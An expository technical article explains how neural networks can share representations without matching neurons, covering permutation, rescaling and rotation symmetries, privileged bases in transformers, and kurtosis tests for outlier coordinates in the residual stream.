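# Why neural networks can share representations without sharing neurons: symmetries, privileged bases and model alignment

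## Two ways to ask whether networks learned the same thing

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training adjusts them until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce two independently trained networks, whose weights differ throughout but which usually perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained one image classifier four times from different random starting weights, and the four networks ranked the correct label first on 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of held-out images.

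Researchers have asked for more than a decade whether such networks also work in the same way inside, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as "the same". Two networks can carry the same information in corresponding layers even though few individual parts of one have a counterpart in the other. Elementary linear algebra explains most of this, and an example with two signals is enough to show it.

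### Layers, units and activations

A network computes in stages. Each stage, a layer, takes in a list of numbers x and puts out a new list h:

h = σ(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. σ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each entry of h is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron, for a given input. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image, and Li and colleagues count all the positions of one filter as a single unit.

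Suppose we run m inputs through the network and record the activations of all n units in a layer. The results form an m × n table X, in which each row holds the whole layer's response to one input and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. (*Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) uses this layout; *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses the transpose, with units as rows.) The columns are what matter for comparing networks. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines what a neuron represents as its column, a vector with m entries.

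A unit's incoming weights are harder to compare than its column, because they refer to units in the previous layer, which also differ between the two networks. The columns can be compared directly because both networks saw the same inputs. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives a further reason to use the column, which is that it describes the unit as a function from inputs to outputs and takes account of which inputs actually occur.

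Two operations on columns will do most of the work. The correlation of two columns, u and v, is

ρ(u, v) = E[(u − μ_u)(v − μ_v)] / (σ_u σ_v)

where E is the average over inputs, μ_u and μ_v are the means, and σ_u and σ_v (no relation to the function σ above) are the standard deviations. It equals 1 when the two units rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Li and colleagues chose it because it ignores scale: a unit whose activations are all twice as large as another's still correlates perfectly with it.

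The span of a set of columns consists of all their weighted sums, Xw for every possible list of weights w. Raghu and colleagues represent a neuron as a column and a layer as the span of its neurons' columns. This definition follows from how networks operate, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, and the span contains exactly the signals those sums can produce.

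### Where the neurons are in a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

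Some of those layers are attention layers, which move information from one token to another. The others are feed-forward layers (also MLP layers, for "multi-layer perceptron"), which process each token's vector by itself. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the output of a feed-forward layer as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

with x the residual stream vector after a rescaling step. The matrix W_in takes the vector into a larger space, σ acts on each coordinate there, and W_out brings the result back down to the size of the stream. The neurons of a transformer are the coordinates in the middle, just after σ. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate neuron j, and column j of W_out determines what the neuron adds to the stream. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.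 GPT-2 medium, a small language model by current standards, has 98,304 of them in all.

The coordinates of the residual stream do not count as neurons here, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. Elhage and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to inspect them individually. In trained models, however, the coordinates do have some special status, which the theory does not predict. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally traced this to the training algorithm in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

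### The universality question

Universality is the idea that separate networks arrive at the same internals. Olah and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature, in their usage, is a quantity the network computes from its input, such as the presence of a curve at a certain angle, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They had seen curve detectors in four vision architectures, but they called their evidence anecdotal.

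The answer matters in practice largely because it affects people who take networks apart to see how they work. If universality holds in a strong form, a description of one network's parts also applies to others, and it makes sense to build a shared catalogue, such as the periodic table of visual features that *Zoom In* suggests might be possible. If universality mostly fails, each important network has to be studied from scratch.

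The claim leaves open whether a feature must be implemented the same way in every network to count as universal. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction, meaning any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and adds that a feature is often a single neuron. The same feature could therefore recur in every network but sit in one neuron in some and be spread across fifty in others. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish representational universality, where two networks' representations contain similar information, from implementation universality, where individual components, such as single neurons, do the same specialised job in both. They also consider separately whether networks compute the same input-output function and whether they use the same algorithm to compute it, which concern behaviour and procedure rather than a layer's contents.

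Applied to the units of one layer, the distinction gives two definitions.

**Neuron-level universality** is the claim that individual units in one network have counterparts in another that respond to the same inputs. In the activation tables, this means that a column of X_A has a correlation near 1 with some column of X_B. High correlation is evidence that two units compute the same thing, but it doesn't prove it. *Zoom In* gives the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, which would fire on many of the same photographs while computing different things.

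**Subspace-level universality** is the claim that groups of units in two networks span the same space of signals, even if individual units carry different signals. Wang and colleagues call two groups an exact match when their spans are equal. Because trained networks never match exactly, they also define an approximate match with tolerance ε, in which each unit's column, in either group, must lie within ε times its own length of the other group's span.

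A test of the subspace definition needs many more inputs than units. With at least as many units as inputs, the columns generally span the whole m-dimensional space, so any two such layers match trivially. Even with enough inputs, equal spans may be a poor measure of similarity between trained networks, as the title of *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) suggests.

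If every unit in each network has a perfect counterpart in the other, the networks agree at the subspace level as well as the neuron level, apart from constant offsets that the next layer's b can absorb. The reverse does not hold, as Li and colleagues found in 2015. They asked whether the units of one network could be reordered to match another's and, where that failed, whether one network's space might be a rotated version of the other's. In their networks, small groups of units spanned subspaces common to several networks, but the individual units spanning them differed.

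Researchers are still studying both questions. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed, because they considered that the smallest possible change, and counted 1–5% of neurons as universal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks such neurons through training, and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looks for shared dimensions, which need not be single neurons, across 162 trained vision models.

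### Two signals, four networks

Suppose a layer has two units. In network A, unit 1 carries a signal s₁, such as the curvature of an edge, and unit 2 carries a signal s₂, such as the edge's brightness. The signals are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset.

Network B carries the same two signals in a mixture:

b₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

b₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Dividing by √2 keeps the variance of each unit at 1. The covariance of b₁ with s₁ is E[(s₁ + s₂)s₁]/√2 = 1/√2, or about 0.71. This is also their correlation, because both variances are 1. The other three pairings of a unit in B with a unit in A give the same number, with a minus sign for b₂ and s₂. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.9 for a match would therefore report that the two layers have no neurons in common.

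Yet B has lost nothing. Adding its two units and dividing by √2 gives back s₁, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives back s₂. More generally, let some later unit take the weighted sum w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ from network A. The same quantity is available from B with different weights:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ = [(w₁ + w₂)/√2] b₁ + [(w₁ − w₂)/√2] b₂

Any linear reader, which uses the layer only through weighted sums, can recover from B whatever it can recover from A. The new weights have the same sum of squares as the old ones, w₁² + w₂². B's units are uncorrelated with variance 1, just like A's, so their correlations don't identify B as the scrambled copy. One could equally well start from B and describe A's units as mixtures. Calling either one the original requires a reason from outside the span to prefer its axes, and a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately can provide one.

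Network C is a much smaller change to A. The two units are swapped, so unit 1 carries s₂ and unit 2 carries s₁. Someone who compares only units with the same index finds a correlation of 0 both times and could wrongly conclude that the networks have nothing in common. A unit's index is just a label, and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence. Comparing every unit of C with every unit of A reveals two perfect matches.

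A fourth network shows why the score of 0.71 is hard to interpret. Suppose network D's two units carry (s₁ + s₃)/√2 and (s₂ + s₄)/√2, where s₃ and s₄ are signals unrelated to A's and to each other. These units also reach 0.71 with their best partners in A, but half of each unit's variance comes from s₃ or s₄, and no weighted sum of D's units removes it. The best linear estimate of s₁ from D therefore captures only half of its variance, while the best estimate from B captures all of it.

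| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Correlation with A, same index | Best correlation over all pairs | Share of A's variance a linear reader recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | (s₁ − s₂)/√2 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |
| C | s₂ | s₁ | 0 and 0 | 1 | 100% |
| D | (s₁ + s₃)/√2 | (s₂ + s₄)/√2 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |

Best-match correlation gives B and D the same score, although B shares everything with A and D shares half.

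The gap can grow much wider with more units. When n is a power of 2, n signals can be combined into n mixtures that stay uncorrelated, with every signal weighted by 1/√n or −1/√n in each mixture. The two layers still have the same span, but every correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other has size 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four units and about 0.03 for 1,024.

Something like network B also occurs in practice. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks from different random starting weights on a toy regression task and plotted the most active units of the last hidden layer across the dataset. The two sets of curves looked quite different, but after a suitable linear transformation of each layer, the leading curves were almost identical up to sign. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might also use six units to span a subspace of human faces while another uses five.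 A one-to-one pairing would then match the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one, even if the two groups span exactly the same space.

### Reordering and mixing

In matrix form, the activation tables of B and C are both the table of A multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix:

X_C = X_A P, with P = [0 1; 1 0]

X_B = X_A R, with R = (1/√2) [1 1; 1 −1]

Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix. P is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. R is a rotation in the broad sense that includes reflections, so it changes the axes but keeps all lengths and angles. A permutation is a special case of such a rotation that only reorders the axes.

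That special property makes C easy to deal with. Reordering keeps each signal whole in a single unit, so a search over pairs of units will find it. B mixes the signals, so the best correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B stays at 0.71, however B's units are ordered. The match for s₁ is a sum of two units and appears in no single column of the table. Recovering it requires solving for the mixing matrix, which means comparing the layers as spaces. How to interpret a poor best match between two trained networks therefore depends on whether the layer's signals can be mixed freely or something ties them to particular units.

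## Changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged

Network C in the example above carries network A's two signals in the opposite order. Swapping the next layer's weights for the two units as well makes C compute exactly the same function as A. A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same for every input.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries, most of which work in the same way. Multiplying the output of one set of weights by an invertible matrix, and the next set of weights by its inverse, leaves the function unchanged if the operation between them commutes with the matrix. An elementwise nonlinearity commutes with very few matrices, while the normalisation in a transformer commutes with every rotation. Inside an attention head, some weight matrices have no nonlinear step between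 them, so any invertible matrix works.

Symmetries limit what we can conclude from comparing two networks. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a symmetry changes a quantity computed from a network's internals, that quantity describes a particular choice of weights rather than the function they compute.

### Reordering hidden units

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units:

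f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Let P be an n × n permutation matrix, and change the weights as follows:

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

The first two changes put the rows of W₁ and the entries of b₁ in a new order, and the third puts the columns of W₂ in the same order. Each unit thus moves to a new position and takes its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights along. The new output is

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂

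= W₂Pᵀ σ(P(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂

= W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

= f(x)

The third line uses σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), which holds because σ applies the same function to every entry, so the entries can be reordered before or after σ is applied. The last line follows because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

There are n! ways to order n units, so every network belongs to a set of n! equivalent copies, all different unless two units have identical weights. Ten units give 3,628,800 copies. A feed-forward layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, and 4,096! has about 13,000 digits. Each layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply across layers. Zhao and colleagues credit this symmetry to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who also constructed a smaller region of weight space that contains a reordered copy of every network.

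The copies matter because training can end at different ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard initialisation treats all the units of a layer alike, so every order of a given set of starting weights is equally likely. Reordering the starting weights reorders the gradients in the same way, so the usual training algorithms, such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam, arrive at a reordered version of the same trained network. An algorithm that gives each unit a learning rate depending on its index is an exception, but such exceptions are unusual.

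Zhu and colleagues used the arbitrary order of hidden units to test whether one language model derives from another. One version of their test pairs the hidden units of two models by the similarity of their weights, then checks whether paired units tend to have the same index. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related, and the tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69. Comparing units by index makes sense for a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, because the fine-tuned model inherits the unit order, but units with the same index in independently trained networks have no particular relationship.

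### Rescaling and sign flips

Some nonlinearities allow a little more than reordering. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c:

ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z)

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the function unchanged, and c can differ for each unit. These changes don't affect correlations between units, but they do affect distances between the weights of two networks and comparisons of raw activation sizes.

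The hyperbolic tangent satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. A layer of n tanh units therefore has 2ⁿ sign patterns for each of its n! orderings. A unit and its flipped counterpart have a correlation of −1, so researchers matching tanh units should count strong negative correlations as matches.

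GPT-2's nonlinearity is the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The GELU has neither property, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) allows only permutations in feed-forward layers that use it.

### Why a hidden layer cannot be rotated

If hidden layers could rotate freely, a scrambled network such as B would be as ordinary as the reordered network C. The derivation for P breaks down for a rotation R, however, because σ(Rz) and Rσ(z) usually differ. Suppose the weighted sums entering two ReLU units are z = (1, −1), and let R be a rotation by 45°:

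R = (1/√2) [1 −1; 1 1]

Rotating first gives Rz = (1.41, 0), and the ReLU leaves this unchanged:

ReLU(Rz) = (1.41, 0)

Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives

R ReLU(z) = (0.71, 0.71)

Multiplying by Rᵀ in the next layer, to undo the rotation, turns (1.41, 0) back into (1, −1). Without the rotation, the ReLU would have set the −1 to zero, and the next layer would have received (1, 0). If the network's output is the sum of the two units, the rotation changes it from 1 to 0.

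No other choice of outgoing weights can fix this, because those weights affect how sharply the layer's output bends but not where it bends. The output of a ReLU layer bends only where one of its units switches on or off. In the original layer, this happens along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. The rotated units compute ReLU((z₁ − z₂)/√2) and ReLU((z₁ + z₂)/√2), so they switch along z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂ instead.

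The only invertible matrices that commute with a layer of ReLUs are permutations, with or without positive rescalings, and of these only the permutations without rescaling are rotations. Two trained networks may still differ in the way A and B do, since two runs never arrive at exactly the same function, but the symmetries of the layer would not explain that difference.

It is harder to show that a list of symmetries is complete. For tanh networks, mathematicians have proved that, under known conditions, two networks computing the same function differ only in the order and signs of their units. ReLU networks can have other, hidden symmetries. For example, a ReLU unit with one input and an incoming weight of 0 always outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no reordering or rescaling turns one version into the other. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, for certain combinations of layer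 widths, the weight settings without hidden symmetries have positive measure, so a random draw of weights has a nonzero, but possibly small, chance of landing on one. They also cite experiments in which the chance of having no hidden symmetries rose with width and fell with depth. For neural networks in general, *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) still lists the existence and number of symmetries as open questions.

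### Gated feed-forward layers

Many language models now use a gated feed-forward layer, which has two input matrices instead of one:

GLU(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the hidden units are the entries of the product. Applying the same permutation to the rows of W_gate, the rows of W_up and the columns of W_down reorders the hidden units.

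Gated units can also be rescaled, whatever σ is. Because W_up x enters the product without passing through σ, multiplying row j of W_up by any nonzero number and dividing column j of W_down by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) includes this rescaling among the symmetries it uses to align models. The number can be negative, so both the size and the sign of a gated unit's activation are arbitrary. The rows of W_gate can be rescaled this way only if σ allows it.

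Rotation fails here because the nonlinearity and the multiplication both act on each entry separately. Both reasons appear in *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing language models at lower numerical precision. The multiplication alone would be enough to rule out rotation. Suppose both branches hold (1, 0), so their product is also (1, 0). Rotating that product by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). If we instead rotate the branches first, each becomes (0.71, 0.71), and their product is (0.5, 0.5).

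### Rotating the residual stream

The linear maps between the residual stream and the layers can absorb a rotation. The only other operation on the way into a layer is a normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. Many models use RMSNorm (root mean square normalisation), which in its plain form is

RMSNorm(x) = √d x / ‖x‖

where d is the number of coordinates in the stream and ‖x‖ is the length of x. A rotation Q leaves lengths unchanged, so

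RMSNorm(Qx) = √d Qx / ‖Qx‖ = Q RMSNorm(x)

Rotation and normalisation therefore give the same result in either order. With the vector and rotation from the ReLU example, RMSNorm leaves both the original vector (1, −1) and the rotated vector (1.41, 0) unchanged. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the squared length to avoid dividing by zero. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) prove in *Privacy from Symmetry* that the identity remains exact with this constant included.

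Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, extended the identity to a theorem about the whole transformer, which they used to shrink language models. Choose a single rotation Q and make these changes throughout the network:

- Multiply every token's starting vector by Q.
- In every attention and feed-forward layer, replace the matrix that reads from the stream, W_in, by W_in Qᵀ.
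- In the same layers, replace the matrix that writes to the stream, W_out, by QW_out, and the bias b_out by Qb_out.
- Replace the output layer's matrix, W_head, by W_head Qᵀ.

The biases added after W_in and W_head stay the same.

To check that nothing changes at the output, follow one token through the network. It starts as Qx instead of x, and RMSNorm turns this into Q RMSNorm(x). The first layer reads it through W_in Qᵀ, and because QᵀQ is the identity, the two rotations cancel. Everything inside the layer, including the activations of its neurons, is then exactly as before. If the layer used to write an update u, it now writes Qu, and the stream becomes

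Qx + Qu = Q(x + u)

The sum Q(x + u) is the old stream in the new axes, so the same argument applies to every later layer. At the end, W_head Qᵀ removes the rotation. All layers must share one rotation because each layer adds its update to the stream. If the stream were in one set of axes and the update in another, their sum would not be a rotated version of x + u.

The residual stream of GPT-2 medium has 1,024 coordinates, so specifying a rotation takes 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 independent numbers. The rotated copies of the network form a continuous family, whereas the copies made by reordering a hidden layer's neurons are separate points in weight space.

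#### Why only rotations and a global scale

The linear maps around the stream could absorb any invertible matrix A. The normalisation is what rules most of them out. If the stream holds Ax and the next layer cancels A with A⁻¹, the layer receives

A⁻¹ RMSNorm(Ax) = √d x / ‖Ax‖

The original layer received √d x / ‖x‖. The next layer's weights can correct for a constant factor between the two, but not for one that varies with x. So there must be a positive constant g such that ‖Ax‖ = g‖x‖ for every x, and the only matrices with this property are rotations multiplied by g. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone fails, because it doubles the length of (1, 0) but doesn't change the length of (0, 1).

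Li and Shen include the factor g among their symmetries. They multiply everything that writes to the stream by gQ and everything that reads from it by Qᵀ alone, because RMSNorm has already removed g.

#### Folding away LayerNorm and learned gains

Real models rarely use the plain form of RMSNorm. Most multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain, and a matrix of unequal gains doesn't commute with most rotations. Others, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates:

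LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + β

Here sd(x) is the standard deviation of the coordinates, γ is the list of gains, and β is a list of learned offsets.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes the part of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this singles out one direction and breaks the symmetry under arbitrary rotations. For example, in two dimensions, LayerNorm without gains and offsets leaves (1, −1) unchanged, and a 45° rotation then gives (1.41, 0). If the rotation comes first, LayerNorm receives (1.41, 0), subtracts the mean to get (0.71, −0.71), and rescales this to (1, −1).

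Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by moving the troublesome parts into the neighbouring weights before they rotate anything. Let W and b be the weights and bias of the linear map after the normalisation, and let x̂ be the normalised vector before gains and offsets. Then

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b)

where diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The map with weights W diag(γ) and bias Wβ + b does the same job with no gains or offsets left in the normalisation.

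The mean subtraction moves in the other direction, into whatever writes to the stream. It is multiplication by a fixed matrix

C = I − (1/d) 11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of d ones. Multiplying every starting vector, every W_out and every b_out by C makes the coordinates of every update average to zero. The stream then always has mean zero, and the normalisation has nothing left to subtract. For such a vector, the standard deviation is ‖x‖/√d, so LayerNorm without gains and offsets is the same operation as plain RMSNorm.

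The converted model computes exactly the same function, and its residual stream can be rotated freely. But the rotated model is an RMSNorm transformer, not another setting of GPT-2's own weights. If the model keeps its LayerNorm, with the gains folded into the neighboring weights, the only rotations that leave the function unchanged are those that map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. In GPT-2 medium, this still allows any rotation within the 1,023 dimensions perpendicular to that vector.

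Yukhimchuk and colleagues tested how well a rotation hides information in individual coordinates. In their setting, a user turns text into token vectors locally and sends them to a server that runs the rest of the model. The server can often recover the text by finding the closest matches in the model's public table of token vectors. To prevent this, they replaced the learned gains with a single number per normalisation, multiplied the vectors by a secret rotation and adjusted the server's weights to match. On versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of tokens that an attacker could identify within ten guesses fell from over 35% to at most 1.3%. The server can still measure the vectors' lengths and the distances between them, because rotations preserve both.

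### The axes inside an attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x from each token's normalised stream vector x. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, which determines how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's result. For each token, the head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by a matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream.

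Apart from a constant factor, the score of token i for token j is

(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QᵀW_K xⱼ

Only the product W_QᵀW_K matters. For any invertible matrix M, one can change the two factors to

W_Q → MW_Q, W_K → (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K

and the product stays the same:

(MW_Q)ᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_QᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_QᵀW_K

The value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way. Multiplying every value vector by the same invertible matrix N also multiplies their weighted average by N. Replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ therefore leaves the head's output unchanged.

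*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes the special case in which M and N are rotations, and explains that rotations leave the function unchanged because there is no elementwise nonlinearity between the paired matrices. M and N can also stretch and shear, because there is no normalisation between these matrices either.

Whole heads behave more like hidden units. The layer adds up their outputs, so their order makes no difference. Theus and colleagues point out that one can also split a head in two. Both new heads keep the original query-key product, while one has α times the original value-output product and the other has 1 − α times it. One head in a model may therefore correspond to two in a model with more heads.

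*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates and builds on an existing completeness theorem for attention layers with a fixed number of heads. If all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads and the choice of an M and an N in each head. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions.

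This theorem covers layers with no position information, and also older models that add position vectors to the tokens before the attention layer, since that changes only the layer's input. Many current models use rotary position encodings (RoPE) instead. RoPE divides the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes

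xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ Θ W_K xⱼ

where Θ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. For M to cancel, it must now pass through Θ at every distance. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves one rotation and one scale factor for each pair of coordinates. In a head with 64 coordinates, the choice of M shrinks from 4,096 free numbers to 64. N remains unrestricted, because RoPE doesn't touch the values.

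Even this smaller freedom makes angles between queries arbitrary. Multiplying the first pair of coordinates by 10 in every query and by 0.1 in every key can greatly change the cosine similarity of two queries. The scores stay the same, because each is a dot product of a query and a key, so the two factors cancel. Yao and colleagues conclude that, with or without RoPE, lengths and angles measured with a fixed dot product at these points in the network are not properties of the model.

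In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. All the query heads in a group must then use the same M, and *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) accounts for this when it aligns such models. *GaugeQuant* applies the same restriction to N. The heads can be reordered only in ways that keep each group together.

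### The known symmetries side by side

The table lists the known symmetries by component. Its last column applies to networks trained from independent starting weights.

| Component | Symmetry group | Comparison it makes meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with any elementwise nonlinearity | Permutations of the n units (n! of them) | Unit with unit by index |
| Hidden layer with ReLU | Permutations, and a positive scale factor for each unit | Also the sizes of single units' activations or weights |
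| Hidden layer with tanh | Permutations, and a sign for each unit | Also the sign of a correlation between units |
| Gated feed-forward layer | Permutations, and a nonzero scale factor for each unit | Unit with unit by index; the size and sign of a unit's activation |
| Residual stream, with gains and mean subtraction folded away | One rotation shared by all layers, and one global scale factor | Coordinate with coordinate, whether by index or by best match |
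| Set of attention heads | Permutations of the heads, within the limits of any grouping | Head with head by index |
| Queries and keys in a head | Invertible matrices; with RoPE, a rotation and a scale factor for each pair of coordinates | Single coordinates; lengths of queries or keys and the angles among them |
| Values in a head | Invertible matrices | Single coordinates; lengths of values and the angles among them |

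## Why some layers have preferred axes and others do not

A layer's symmetries determine which changes of axes leave the network's function unchanged, but not which of the equivalent versions training produces. This matters most for the residual stream, whose coordinates can be rotated freely after some adjustments to the normalisation. In trained transformers, a few of those coordinates still hold values far larger than the rest.

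A set of coordinate axes is a privileged basis if the architecture or the training process treats those axes differently from other directions. It makes sense to ask what a single coordinate does in a layer with a privileged basis, but in other layers there is no more reason to study a coordinate than a random direction.

The definition requires only that the axes are special. They need not carry features a person can interpret or correspond to the axes of a network trained from another seed, though people often confuse these properties. For example, a feed-forward layer with random weights already has special axes because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. But it has learned no features, and there is no reason to expect its units to match those of another random layer.

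Interpretable axes need not correspond between networks either. Sound engineers store a stereo recording as left and right channels, or as their sum and difference. Both pairs make sense to a listener, and they are related in the same way as networks A and B above. If one network's units carried left and right and another's carried the sum and difference, a researcher could label all four units and still find no match above 0.71 (for uncorrelated channels of equal loudness). Conversely, two networks might each contain a unit that responds to the same unrelated inputs. Those units would correspond perfectly but would not be interpretable.

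de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, draw a similar line between convergence, which one can measure without any notion of meaning, and content, which requires an outside feature to compare with.

### Where the architecture picks out axes

The elementwise nonlinearity of a feed-forward layer privileges the layer's units because it doesn't commute with rotations. The choice of axes also affects what the layer can do with a signal. Suppose a signal is either 0 or 1 and other signals add interference of up to ±0.2. If a single ReLU unit carries the signal, a bias of −0.2 removes the interference when the signal is 0 and leaves an output of at least 0.6 when it is 1.

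If the signal is instead spread evenly over 100 units, each holds 1/√100 = 0.1 of it, with the same interference in each. After a bias of −0.2, a unit responds only if its interference exceeds 0.1, so the layer loses most of the signal along with the noise.

Training therefore favors aligning features with individual units. But a network with more features than units can't give every feature its own unit, and many units do respond to several unrelated features. According to de Varda and colleagues, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) start from the idea that hard tasks have few solutions, so different networks trained on them converge, and show that with elementwise nonlinearities this convergence extends to single units.

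That account doesn't cover the residual stream, where no such nonlinearity acts and the architecture gives no coordinate a special role. If training didn't favor any coordinates either, a feature would point in a random direction and contribute roughly 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, that is less than 3%.

The output layer singles out some directions in the stream because it scores each possible next token by the dot product of the final stream vector and that token's own vector. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, treats these token vectors as privileged directions in an otherwise arbitrary space, and Guda proposes measuring the stream's geometry relative to the vector of the token the model predicts. But the token vectors are not coordinate axes, since Oskin's models have 50,257 of them in a stream with 768 coordinates. They also rotate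 when the stream rotates, so they can't explain why particular coordinates would stand out.

### Outlier coordinates and the kurtosis test

Tim Dettmers observed that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues investigated why these outliers lie along coordinates. They reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through the model and, following Dettmers, counted any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded this threshold at least once. Other thresholds gave similar results.

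They also wanted a measure that needed no threshold, and chose the kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates x₁, …, x_d of one token's stream vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴] / [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis of the coordinates of each token's activation vector and averaged it over many tokens. Without a privileged basis, the average should be about 3, because each feature would point in a random direction. The standard way to draw a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian with mean 0 and then rescale the vector to length 1. This works because such a Gaussian looks the same in every set of perpendicular axes. Each feature therefore adds an approximately Gaussian number to each coordinate. Sums of independent Gaussians are also Gaussian, so the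 coordinates of the whole vector should look like d draws from a single Gaussian. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, since a Gaussian variable z with mean 0 and variance 1 satisfies E[z⁴] = 3E[z²] = 3.

A single outlier can change the kurtosis substantially. If 1,279 coordinates are draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 and one more coordinate is 20, the average fourth power is about 128 and the average square is about 1.312, so the kurtosis is 128/1.312², or about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, at roughly 0.56 each, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3.

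A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the feature strengths might follow a Gaussian distribution. The test also gives no evidence about whether the axes are interpretable or whether networks trained from other seeds share them.

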